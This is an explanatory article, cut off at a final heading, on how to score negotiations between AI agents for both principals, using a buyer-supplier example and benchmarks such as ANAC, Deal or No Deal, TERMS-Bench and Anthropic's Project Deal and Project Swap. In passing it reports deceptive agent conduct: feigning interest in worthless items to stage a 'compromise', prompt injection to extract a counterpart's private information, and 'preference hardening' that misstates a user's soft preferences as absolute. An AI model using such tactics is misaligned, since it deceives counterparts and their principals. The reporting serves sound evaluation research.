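# Scoring negotiations between AI agents for both parties: joint gain, fairness, durability and relationships

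## What is judged when two AI agents make a deal

In an automated negotiation, software agents settle the terms of a deal for people or organisations, called principals. The agent on the other side is the counterpart. Older agents exchanged formal offers, while current ones run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and bargain in ordinary conversation. Each principal privately tells their agent what they want and how much they want it. The two agents then write to each other until they agree on terms. If one walks away or time runs out first, there is no deal.

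Evaluators usually ask how well a negotiating agent did for its own principal. They can also ask whether the deal served both principals, which requires knowing what each wanted and what each would have had without the deal.

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real market of this sort that ran for a week in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude model interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell or buy and at what price. Agents built from those interviews then haggled with one another on the office messaging system without human intervention. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the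 median price was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7 whose midpoint meant the deal favoured neither side. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, but it gives evaluators good reason not to rely on principals' own judgments of how well they did.

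The evaluator also can't simply trust what the agents believed about their principals. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a sequel in which employees' agents traded books. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking after a five-minute chat agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, compared with about half by guessing. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their participants, and less to how they traded. Many laboratory tests avoid this problem by assigning the preferences, so the evaluator knows exactly what every deal is worth to each side.

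### A buyer, a supplier and three issues

Suppose a buyer, B, and a supplier, S, must settle the price, the speed of delivery and the length of the contract. Each outcome is worth some number of points to each side, and each agent knows only its own principal's points.

| Issue | Outcome | Points for B | Points for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | p, anywhere from 0 to 40 | 40 − p | p |
| Delivery | fast | 40 | 0 |
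| Delivery | slow | 0 | 10 |
| Contract | long | 0 | 50 |
| Contract | short | 10 | 0 |

If the talks fail, B can buy elsewhere and S can sell elsewhere. A side's outside option is what it gets without a deal, which here is worth 25 points to B and 20 to S. A side's gain is the value of the deal to it minus the value of its outside option. If a side's gain is negative, the deal harms it, because it would have done better to walk away. Economists call a deal "individually rational" when it harms neither side. The joint gain is the sum of the two gains.

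If the deal has fast delivery and a long contract, B gets 40 − p from the price and 40 from the delivery, for a total of 80 − p. Subtracting its outside option of 25 leaves a gain of 55 − p. S gets p from the price and 50 from the contract, and subtracting its outside option of 20 leaves a gain of 30 + p. The joint gain is 85 at any price because p cancels when the two gains are added. The price also cancels in the other combinations.

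| Delivery and contract | B's gain | S's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, long | 55 − p | 30 + p | 85 |
| slow, long | 15 − p | 40 + p | 55 |
| fast, short | 65 − p | p − 20 | 45 |
| slow, short | 25 − p | p − 10 | 15 |

Fast and long is by far the best combination. Both sides also gain at every price the rules allow, B by at least 15 and S by at least 30.

Unlike the other two issues, price is fixed-sum when bargained over alone, because each point S wins is a point B loses. In the folding bike example, $27 moved from one employee to another and the bike stayed the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. Each side has a reservation value, the worst price it should accept, and the prices between the buyer's and the seller's reservation values form the zone of possible agreement. If delivery and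 contract were fixed at slow and short, B could pay at most 25 and S could accept no less than 10, so the zone would run from 10 to 25. Its width, 15, is the joint gain in the table's last row.

When delivery and contract length are also negotiable, the two sides have mixed interests. They still compete over price, but both can gain because they value the other issues differently. With fast delivery, S loses 10 points and B gains 40. With a long contract, B loses 10 points and S gains 50. If S agrees to fast delivery and B agrees to a long contract, the joint gain rises from 15 to 85. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this for a benchmark of shopping, food delivery, taxi and rental deals. Each side's utility is a weighted sum of the non-price terms, plus the price for the seller or minus the price for the buyer. The price cancels when the two utilities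 are added, so the joint surplus is largest when every other term is set where the two sides' combined value is highest.

Agents can easily miss this. Suppose they settle on slow delivery, a short contract and a price of 20. S gets its way on delivery and B on the contract, but each cares more about the other issue. Both score 30 points, which is only 5 more than B's outside option and 10 more than S's. At the same price, fast delivery and a long contract would have given B a gain of 35 and S a gain of 50. The settlement still looks like a model compromise because the price is exactly in the middle, each side wins one issue and their scores are equal.

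*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes an experiment around the same trap. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite preferences. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields 400. The experiment is designed to test the paper's prediction that language models left to themselves will settle for the even split.

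A worse deal is slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20. S gets 80 points, a gain of 60, while B gets 20, which is 5 fewer than it would have had by walking away. This would be a success if the score were the number of deals closed. It would also look good on joint gain, which at 55 is far above the 15 of the bad compromise, so the scorer has to check B's gain separately.

The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one side without making the other worse off. Every deal with fast delivery and a long contract is on it, and neither of the two deals just described is. A deal on the frontier can still leave one side worse off than no deal. Fast delivery, a short contract and a price of 5 give B 85 points and S only 5, which is 15 below S's outside option. This deal is on the frontier because no other deal makes one side better off and leaves the other at least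 as well off. An evaluator can tell whether a deal is on the frontier from each side's own ranking of the deals alone, but to add the two sides' gains together she needs units that mean the same for both. The example has such units because each point of price moves one point from B to S, and Liu and colleagues get them by stating everything in money.

### Four questions about a deal

To judge whether a deal served both sides, an evaluator needs to find out whether both gained, whether the division was fair, whether the agreement will last, and how good the parties' relationship is afterwards.

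We can't answer any of these questions from one agent's score. Suppose S's agent reports 80 points. It might have agreed on slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20, the deal that leaves B worse off than no deal. Or it might have agreed on fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 30, which also gives S 80 points but leaves B with a gain of 25. S's score is the same in both cases, but B is 30 points better off with the second deal.

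One party's score can't measure fairness either, because any rule for judging a division needs both parties' gains. Whether the agreement will hold depends on what happens after the score is recorded, including whether S delivers on time, whether B pays, and whether either tries to leave the deal. A buyer that discovers it signed for 5 points less than its outside option has an obvious motive to look for a way out. The supplier's agent could also have reached its 80 points by explaining patiently or by bluffing. The score would be the same, but the two negotiations would leave very different subjective value, which is how a party feels afterwards about the outcome, itself, the process and the relationship.

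### How the first contests kept score

Researchers had most of these concepts from the start but made limited use of them in ranking agents. The longest-running test is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010 with seven teams. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) describes its first six years. Agents traded formal offers on a shared software platform, negotiating several issues at once without knowing each other's preferences. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the format as a round-robin with private, fixed preferences, in which the organisers used to score each agent by its average individual utility across all sessions.

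According to *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022), the organisers judged agents solely on their own utility until 2014, and after that also on social welfare, the sum of utilities in the negotiations they took part in. The organisers added outside options to the rules in 2012, and by 2015 they had separate prizes for individual and joint utility.

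One of the lessons Baarslag and colleagues drew from those years is that agents should not be too nice, because uncooperative agents exploit nice ones. They made this conditional on human emotions playing no part, as in such a contest. The lesson also comes from agents whose designers were trying to win, mostly on their own utility, and a later result complicates it. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that one of three agents that tied for first place in a supply-chain track of the 2025 edition, AlmostEqualAgent, had a strategy of sharing the surplus proportionally and reaching agreement quickly. The organisers ranked that track on profit alone, so the agent's generosity evidently did not keep it from first place.

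By 2020 researchers were measuring more than the prizes rewarded. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) reports each agent's utility, its opponent's utility, the sum of the two and the rate of agreement. It also reports how far the agreements were from the Pareto frontier and from the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The agent tuned in the paper won its tournament with 5.1% more utility than the runner-up, which it also beat on every other measure.

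The leagues still score agents on their own utility. In 2025, the main league used individual utility and Nash distance, and the supply-chain league used accumulated profit. For an upcoming edition of the main league, Aydoğan and colleagues plan to reward agents partly for how well they deceive their opponents. That may be a sensible way to study deception and the defences against it, but it would work against finding agents that serve both principals.

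### "Deal or No Deal?" and its three numbers

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) extended scoring from formal offers to free conversation. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole pool, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the people in these dialogues. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which it negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitator with its own points as the reward. The strongest version also simulated how the conversation might continue before it chose each message.

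They reported each party's average score, the percentage of dialogues that ended in agreement, and the percentage of agreed deals that were Pareto optimal, meaning on the frontier.

| Agent and partner | Agent's score | Partner's score | Agreed | Agreed deals that were Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator against imitator | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Strongest agent against imitator | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
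| Imitator against humans | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Strongest agent against humans | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Against the imitator, the agent scored more, closed more deals, and had more of those deals turn out Pareto optimal, all of which would normally count in its favor, while its partner's score fell from 5.5 to 4.2. The combined score rose from 10.9 to 12.5, so the agent was finding value that the imitators had missed, but it kept all of that gain and took another 1.3 points from its partner.

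The result was worse against people. The strongest agent kept repeating its demands, and many people walked away, even though they got nothing for doing so. On average, both sides ended up with less than when people faced the plain imitator. The share of Pareto-optimal deals still rose to 82.4%, because it counts only the deals that people agreed to. Lewis and colleagues also found that the agent feigned interest in items that were worthless to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving them up. They had not designed this trick, but it raised the agent's own score, which was the reward.

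In this task, no item has a negative value and failure to agree is worth zero, so no deal can leave anyone worse off than no deal. A benchmark built this way also cannot test whether an agent avoids the kind of harm that B suffers in the buyer and supplier example.

### What has replaced those measures

Evaluations published in 2026 have moved away from counting deals, largely because capable models now close nearly all the deals they should. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang et al., 2026), language models haggle over price with a simulated counterpart whose hidden limits the evaluator knows. Among the agents that closed at least 97% of the feasible deals, the share of the available surplus that an agent captured ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. The agent with the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, captured the smallest share. The benchmark also includes episodes in which no price suits both sides and, unlike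 a plain deal rate, counts an agreement in those episodes as a failure.

But *TERMS-Bench* still scores only one side. Because price is the only open term, whatever share of the surplus the agent does not capture in a deal goes to the counterpart. The agent at 99.9% took 0.523 of the surplus in the deals it closed, leaving the counterpart 0.477, and it would have had to leave less to score higher. This is a reasonable measure of haggling skill, but it doesn't test whether an agent can find a trade like fast delivery for a long contract, because the game contains no such trade.

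Other recent work compares the result with the best that the two sides could have reached together. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on supply-chain bargaining, reports the agreement rate, the number of rounds, and the share of the largest possible surplus that the agents realised, before and after a deduction for delay. It separately tracks contracts that are irrational for one of the parties. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also measures individual rationality, strategic effectiveness and allocative efficiency separately, and has every model play every other in both roles. An evaluator can then see which models tend to draw the other side into deals that harm it. In the buyer and supplier example, this would count against an S agent that keeps arriving at slow, long and 20, however high its own score.

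Liu and colleagues come closest to the full problem, with several terms open at once and each side's weights hidden from the other. A contract is valid only if neither side's utility is below zero, and the main score combines whether the agents reached a valid deal, how much joint welfare the deal created and how quickly they reached it. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. The models talked fluently and agreement rates were high, but they often failed to find out what the other side wanted and settled for contracts that left joint value unused, much as B and S do with their even-looking 30 points each.

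Scores of this kind help measure joint gain and provide the information needed to judge fairness, but they don't cover what happens after the agents agree. ANAC's supply-chain league goes a little further, because a simulated factory that fails to meet its contracts pays a penalty, which reduces the profit used to rank it. Even so, the league counts a broken contract only as a cost to the agent that broke it.

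## Choosing the test and finding out what each side wants

Every gain in the buyer and supplier example depends on two columns of points, one for B and one for S. An evaluator who makes up the points knows exactly what each deal is worth, but she is testing agents on preferences that nobody has. She can ask real people what they want instead, but any mistake she makes in measuring their preferences will carry over into her scores. The four kinds of test in common use differ mainly in where the points come from.

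### From payoff tables to real goods

In the simplest test, the evaluator assigns each agent a payoff table like B's or S's. She can then change one number and rerun the negotiation. For example, if she raises B's outside option from 25 to 45, B's agent should refuse to pay more than 35 for fast delivery and a long contract.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control to separate knowing what the other side wants from using that knowledge. The researchers gave language-model agents information about their partner's preferences in a negotiation with several issues. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get better deals. Agents often responded to what they thought the other side valued without asking for something they valued highly themselves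 in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on the weights each side actually placed on the issues. The researchers then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted for it. This made individual turns look more strategic, and someone reading only the transcripts might well have concluded that it helped, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

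These games don't require an agent to work out what its principal wants, because the instructions already assign values, such as "fast delivery: 40". A real purchasing manager is more likely to say that late parts have been a headache this year, and the agent has to judge how much fast delivery matters relative to price.

In business-school cases, each side gets a confidential brief, for example as a job candidate or a recruiter, and has to work out its priorities from a page or two of prose. PieArena, a benchmark for language models, takes its scenarios from an MBA negotiation course. Some cases include a points table, so scoring is exact. Others give only facts and a rough order of priorities, so two evaluators could reasonably assign different point values from the same brief. Students have negotiated these cases for years, which allows models to be compared with people. For the same reason,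 popular cases and their teaching notes may well be in a model's training data, and a model that remembers the solution will look like a good negotiator.

Written scenarios are also easy to repeat. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business press, describes work by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who had AI agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations over employment contracts, leases and other matters. In one tactic she found, an agent tried to extract its counterpart's private information by prompt injection, which means planting text that the other model will treat as an instruction. Evaluators using confidential briefs need to check for this, because an agent that succeeds will know both sides' point values.

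A simulated market with private valuations has no story, but it lets the evaluator test many more variations. For each run, she draws both sides' values from a known range and tells each agent only its own. AgenticPay, for instance, gives its simulated buyers and sellers private valuations of the products they trade. Because the evaluator knows how she drew the values, she can work out what ideally rational agents would have achieved with the same limited information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does this with a Bayesian benchmark, a model of bargainers who revise their beliefs about the other side according to the rules of probability. The theory behind it predicts that rational agents will agree within two rounds whenever a gain is possible, so longer haggling is evidence of a fault in the agents. The more capable models in the study realised more of the available surplus and more reliably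 avoided contracts that were irrational for a party.

That comparison is fairer than measuring how far the agents fell short of the best possible deal, since some of the shortfall may come from facts that neither agent could have known. But the values are still drawn at random, whereas real principals change their minds, forget to mention things and often want something for reasons that also affect the other terms.

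Only a test with real goods and real people covers everything from the first conversation with the principal to the item the principal takes home. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that could hardly have come up if the agent had worked from a payoff table. But real people don't come with a payoff table, so the evaluator has to ask them what their deals are worth to them, and they can answer carelessly or inconsistently. She can also exchange the goods only once, so she can only simulate what would have happened with a different agent.

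### Project Swap

Anthropic's second market, Project Swap, published on 24 September 2026, removed some of the uncertainty about what participants wanted. According to Realtid, 201 employees took part. They came from six offices, and each brought a book to give away. After the short chat about their reading, each participant's agent pitched the book, haggled and agreed swaps with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The participants' book rankings gave Anthropic a ground truth, an independent record for checking how well each agent had represented its person.

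Ten books make 45 pairs, so a 61% match means the agent got 27 or 28 pairs right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. An agent that gets 17 or 18 pairs wrong will often choose the wrong book when offered two, although the result may still be surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, as Anthropic says.

A ranking is also limited as ground truth. It gives the order of the books but not how much more someone wants one than the next, so an evaluator can't use it to add up two people's gains. It also doesn't show which books the person would rather do without. A participant might like only the top three and have no use for the other seven. An evaluator could fix this by adding "no swap" to the list as an eleventh item and counting any book ranked below it as a harm. The omission may not have mattered much in Project Swap, because people were giving away books they no longer wanted and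 had little to lose, but it would matter a good deal in a test with goods that people were happy to keep.

The rankings were most useful after the event. Because they stayed the same whatever the agents did, Anthropic could re-run every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and it found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Realtid reports that the half of the agents told to be ruthless did better by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the half told to also make sure everybody got a book they liked. Moving from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus brought an improvement six times as large, or about 0.12. Since 0.02 is presumably rounded, the true improvement from changing models could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.15.

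Realtid does not explain how Anthropic built the scale, so 0.12 shouldn't be read as 12% of the joint gain. The figures also describe how well agents did for their own principals, so the ruthless agents might have earned their 0.02 by finding better matches or by taking it from the people on the other side. One way to find out would be to compare the average result for all participants on a floor where every agent is ruthless with the average on a floor where every agent is cooperative. If the advantage was only a transfer, it should disappear in that comparison.

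Anthropic blamed the market's shortfall more on poor information than on poor trading. An evaluator who knows the ground truth can separate the two causes by calculating the true value of three deals: the best one available given what the principals really want, the one that would look best given what the agents believe, and the one the agents made. The drop from the first value to the second is the loss from poor information, and the drop from the second to the third is the loss from poor trading. In the buyer and supplier example, suppose the best deal is worth 85, the deal that looks best under the agents' mistaken beliefs is really worth 55, and the agents settle on slow delivery and a short contract, worth 15. Of the 70 points they missed, 30 come from poor information and 40 from poor trading.

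Better information might help agents less in a harder negotiation. The agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested had good information about the other side but failed to use it to get better deals. This is compatible with Project Swap's finding, because the information its agents lacked was about their own principals. Those agents were also swapping one book for another, which left few terms to trade against each other. An agent bargaining over price, delivery and contract length has to understand its principal and also know what to ask for in exchange for each concession.

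According to Realtid, a report by Anthropic's researchers compares AI agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Evaluators could easily add such a test to any evaluation with real principals. Before the negotiation starts, they would give the principal and the agent the same choices separately and compare their answers.

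### What one wrong number does

Suppose that after its briefing, B's agent believes fast delivery is worth 5 points to B, when it is really worth 40. Everything else it believes is correct. Slow delivery is worth 10 points to S, so slow delivery appears better for the pair than fast delivery.

| Delivery and contract | Joint gain as B's agent sees it | True joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| fast, long | 50 | 85 |
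| slow, long | 55 | 55 |
| fast, short | 10 | 45 |
| slow, short | 15 | 15 |

The agents agree on slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 10. B gains 5 points and S gains 50. If the evaluator scores this negotiation using the beliefs in the agent's log, she will record that both sides gained and that the agents reached 55 out of a possible 55 points. The true maximum is 85, so they reached only 65% of it. With fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 25, B would have gained 30 and S 55, so the mistake left both worse off.

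B did gain 5 points from the deal the agents made, as the log shows. The log's error concerns the deal they passed over, so the evaluator could not find it by studying the final agreement.

The opposite mistake can hide a harm. Suppose fast delivery is worth only 5 points to B, but the agent believes it is worth 40 and agrees to fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 30. The agent calculates that B gains 25 points, but B actually loses 10 and should have bought elsewhere.

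A ranking test like Project Swap's would probably have passed B's agent in the original example. At any fixed price, the four combinations of delivery and contract make six pairs, and the agent ranks five of them the way B does. The exception is fast delivery with a long contract against slow delivery with a short one, and the agents aren't choosing between those two. The agent correctly believes that B prefers fast delivery to slow when the contract is long. The joint gain is lost because the agent doesn't know how strong that preference is, which a ranking doesn't measure.

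The average size of an agent's errors isn't a good guide to the damage either. If the agent had believed that fast delivery was worth 15 points to B, it would still have been wrong by 25, but it would have seen that 15 was more than S's 10 and looked for a deal with fast delivery. Understating the value might have helped it hold out for a lower price, although it might also have made it walk away from a deal that B should have taken. The error reduces the pair's joint gain when the believed value falls below 10, because the agent then misjudges which delivery option is better for the pair.

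So the agent doesn't need to know the exact value of fast delivery to find the best combination. Once it learns that fast delivery lowers S's score by 10 points, it only needs to know whether B would pay 10 more for it. A quick message to the principal during the talks could have recovered 30 points, but agents in Project Deal couldn't send one. Realtid, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic is now considering how often an agent should check in with its principal during a negotiation. An evaluator could test this by allowing each agent a few questions and seeing whether it asks the ones whose answers would change the deal.

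### Assigned, stated or inferred

Assigned preferences are the best choice when the evaluator wants to know whether agents can find good trades. Any failure then comes from the negotiation, and she can compare models without worrying that one had a principal who explained their preferences more clearly. If she wants to know whether agents would serve actual people, she needs to ask those people what they want, and the way she asks will affect what she can score.

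Most people can rank what they want quickly, but to add gains together, she has to find out how much of one thing a principal would give up for another. She might ask B to choose between slow delivery at a price of 0 and fast delivery at a price of 20. B would take fast delivery, so she raises its price until B is indifferent, at 40. Fast delivery is therefore worth 40 points of price to B. She can ask S the same kind of question about a long contract, and both answers will be in points of price. To value the outside option, she has to ask separately about the worst terms the principal would accept before walking away.

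Principals have reasons to misstate these things. S may claim to have a better outside option than it does so that its agent will bargain harder. If the evaluator uses that claim as ground truth, some good deals will look as if they harmed S. It helps to collect the answers for scoring separately from the agent's briefing and to tell principals that neither agent will see them. Experimental economists often also carry out one of the person's choices, picked at random, so that a careless or dishonest answer could leave them with a worse outcome. The evaluator should collect the answers before the negotiation, since people who have seen the result may adjust what they say they wanted. Rankings of complete outcomes, which Anthropic collected at the end of Project Deal, are a useful addition because a person may value a bundle of goods differently from the items in it.

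A written mandate would help too. Realtid reports that Anthropic has looked into having users sign a document, legally similar to a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it should follow. The document is presumably meant to clarify the agent's authority, but it would also give the evaluator a record of what the principal asked for before the outcome was known. It would not replace the trade-off questions, because a principal can sign a mandate that says "fast delivery preferred" without being asked how much fast delivery is worth.

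Inferred preferences are estimates based on offers, messages or past behaviour. Agents need them because the counterpart's preferences are private. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) tests a method for negotiations with several parties, in which a language model extracts signals from the other parties' messages and the estimator combines these with their offers. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the estimated and true preferences, was 159, compared with 189 for a version that did not use the messages. When all the agents used the method, they had the highest rate of agreements acceptable to everyone, at 0.62. The errors were also spread more evenly across the agents than those of a rival method that relied on a language model for the estimates. That evenness matters for two-sided scoring because an agent that consistently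 misreads one party is likely to propose deals that serve that party badly.

The researchers could calculate those errors only because they had the true preferences to compare with the estimates. An evaluator who has only estimates can't tell how wrong they are, and her reasoning can easily become circular. If she infers what B wants from the offers B's agent accepted, nearly every deal will look good for B. In the example of the wrong number, she would see that the agent never pushed for fast delivery and conclude, as the agent did, that B hardly cared about it.

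An agent's messages can also mislead her by overstating its user's preferences. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) lists "preference hardening" as one of the behaviours its judge looks for in negotiations between agents. An agent does this when it presents a soft preference, or something its user would accept as a last resort, to the other agent as an absolute constraint. B prefers a short contract, but only by 10 points. Suppose its agent writes that B cannot sign a long contract, and S's agent believes it. They settle on fast delivery, a short contract and a price of 21, which gives B a gain of 44 and S a gain of 1. An evaluator who believed the message would rule out every long contract and conclude that the pair had achieved the maximum joint gain of 45, when the true maximum is still 85. She could catch this by comparing what each agent claimed about its principal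 with what the principal had said in the briefing.

### When a principal cares about the other side

Some principals want their agent to look after the counterpart's principal too. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice because the market was among coworkers and because he wanted to help other people explore their hobbies. Being thought of as nice benefits him, so it belongs with his own gains even if it is hard to quantify. His wish to help other people with their hobbies is about their gains, and it causes problems if the evaluator adds it to his.

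Suppose B cares about S and values each point of S's gain at half a point. With fast delivery and a long contract, B's own gain is 55 − p and S's is 30 + p. Adding half of S's gain to B's brings B's total to 70 − p/2. The sum for the two sides is then 100 + p/2. The price no longer cancels because the evaluator has counted S's gain once for S and again, at half weight, for B. The highest-scoring deal is now the one with the highest price, 40, and B's agent could raise the joint score just by making B pay more.

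The check for harm also stops working. A deal with slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20 leaves B 5 points worse off than no deal and gives S a gain of 60. Adding half of S's gain, 30 points, to B's score brings B's total to 25, so the deal passes.

It seems better to measure each side's gain without counting its concern for the other side, and to treat that concern as an instruction to its agent. For example, B might tell its agent that S should gain at least 40. The most B can then gain is 45, with fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 10. Without the instruction, B could have gained 55 while S gained 30. An agent that gets 45 for B has done as well as its instruction allowed, so the evaluator should score it against a maximum of 45, not 55.

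A reasonable objection is that B's concern for S is as much a part of what B wants as fast delivery is. An agent that ignored this concern and brought back a gain of 55 would have failed B while appearing to do very well. The evaluator can meet most of this objection by reporting, alongside the gains, whether the agent followed B's instruction. If B knowingly accepts a loss to help S, the evaluator should record both the loss and B's authorisation. She then needs to check that the wish to help S came from B. In Project Swap, half of the agents tried to get everybody a book they liked because the experiment's instructions told them to, and an agent could just as easily be generous with its principal's money because of how a company had trained it.

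## Checking that both sides gained and how much joint gain was missed

An evaluator who knows what each side wants can score a deal with four calculations. She should do them in order, because a deal that harms one side can still score well on the later ones. The deal gives the buyer (B) vB points and the supplier (S) vS points, and their outside options are worth oB and oS.

1. Find each side's gain: gB = vB − oB and gS = vS − oS. If either gain is negative, the deal fails the test of mutual benefit, however good the other numbers are.
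2. Add the gains to get the joint gain: J = gB + gS.
3. Divide by the maximum to get the efficiency: E = J / Jmax, where Jmax is the largest joint gain available from any deal that harms neither side.
4. Measure the distance to the Pareto frontier. On a graph with B's gain on one axis and S's on the other, this is the straight line from the deal to the nearest frontier deal. If that deal has gains fB and fS, the distance is √((gB − fB)² + (gS − fS)²).

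The table applies these steps to five deals between B and S, measuring distance only to frontier deals that harm neither side.

| Delivery, contract, price | B's gain | S's gain | Harms neither side | Joint gain | Efficiency | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, short, 20 | 5 | 10 | yes | 15 | 18% | 49.5 |
| slow, long, 10 | 5 | 50 | yes | 55 | 65% | 21.2 |
| slow, long, 20 | −5 | 60 | no | 55 | 65% | 22.4 |
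| fast, short, 5 | 60 | −15 | no | 45 | 53% | 45.3 |
| fast, long, 20 | 35 | 50 | yes | 85 | 100% | 0 |

The even-looking compromise in the first row passes the mutual-benefit test but achieves only 15 of the 85 points available. The two deals with slow delivery and a long contract have the same efficiency, so only the first calculation shows that B should sign one and refuse the other.

A gain of zero passes the test, since the deal leaves that side no worse off. But an evaluator who wants to claim that both sides benefited should require both gains to be above zero.

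The distance can mislead if she measures it to the whole frontier, which includes deals that harm someone. The deal with slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20 would then be about 14 points away instead of 22. The nearest frontier deals have the same delivery and contract but a price just above 30, and leave B 15 points worse off than no deal. An agent could therefore score better on this measure by hurting B more.

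For deals that harm neither side in this example, the distance is the missing joint gain divided by √2, so it adds no information beyond the efficiency. It's more useful when the two sides' points are in different units and the evaluator can't properly add them. Even then, the distance depends on how she scales each side's points. Doubling all of S's points would change the distance but not which deals are on the frontier, so it's worth reporting how often the agents reach the frontier as well as their average distance from it.

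### Why the deal rate misleads

Suppose three pairs of agents each negotiate for B and S ten times. The first pair always settles on the compromise. The second fails four times and finds the best combination of delivery and contract the other six. The third always agrees on the deal that harms B.

| Record over ten negotiations | Deals closed | B's total gain | S's total gain | Joint gain | Efficiency |
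|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten at slow, short, 20 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 18% |
| six at fast, long, 20 | 6 | 210 | 300 | 510 | 60% |
| ten at slow, long, 20 | 10 | −50 | 600 | 550 | 65% |

The second pair ranks last on deal rate, although it produces more than three times as much joint gain as the first. Two deals at 85 points add up to more than ten at 15, so the second pair would fall behind the first only if it failed to reach a deal in at least nine of every ten negotiations.

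The third pair has a perfect deal rate and the largest joint gain, but each of its deals left B worse off than no deal would have. So replacing deal rate with joint gain isn't enough. If the evaluator ranks agents by joint gain without first checking for harm, she will choose this pair.

A high deal rate is also easy to achieve. *TERMS-Bench*, the price-haggling benchmark, includes a simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It closed 99.9% of the feasible deals, as many as any language model, but captured only 0.387 of the available surplus for its own side, compared with 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 closed 95.1%, fewer than most of the leading models, but came second on surplus because it captured more in the deals it closed.

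Deal rate measures joint gain perfectly when price is the only open term, because every deal in the zone of possible agreement then has the same joint gain, and the parties can lose it only by failing to agree. Deal rate may therefore have seemed a reasonable measure to people who worked mainly with price haggling. It stops working once delivery and contract length are also open.

### Counting failures and correct refusals

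When a negotiation fails, both sides fall back on their outside options and gain nothing. If a deal could have benefited both, the evaluator should count the failure as zero joint gain and keep the missed 85 points in the denominator. Leaving failures out would give the second pair an efficiency of 100% instead of 60%. It would also let agents raise their average by abandoning every negotiation that looked difficult.

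It helps to report the agreement rate and the efficiency of the deals made separately. When every negotiation has the same maximum, overall efficiency is the first multiplied by the second. The first pair scores 100% times 18% and needs to find better deals, while the second scores 60% times 100% and needs to close more of them. *TERMS-Bench* splits its one-sided surplus in the same way. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, had both problems, agreeing in 52.2% of feasible episodes and capturing 0.363 of the surplus when it did, which gives 0.189 overall.

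Some negotiations should end without a deal. Suppose B's outside option is worth 90 points instead of 25. Fast delivery and a long contract give B at most 80 points, even at a price of zero, so B would lose at least 10 points and S would gain at least 30. The joint gain is 20 at any price, but B would benefit only if S paid it to sign, and the rules don't allow a negative price. The other combinations are no better, so B's agent should reject the deal.

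This is why Jmax covers only deals that harm neither side. When there are no such deals, the evaluator can't calculate an efficiency. She should put these negotiations in a separate group and report how often the agents correctly refused.

A third of the 1,800 episodes that each model plays in *TERMS-Bench* are of this kind. The simulated counterpart never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any agreement in these episodes would harm the tested agent. Twelve of the 13 language models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in about one in 600 episodes. This is encouraging, but the agents knew their exact limits and had only a price to compare with them. A bad deal is harder to recognize when the loss comes from several terms together.

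### How close agents come to the frontier

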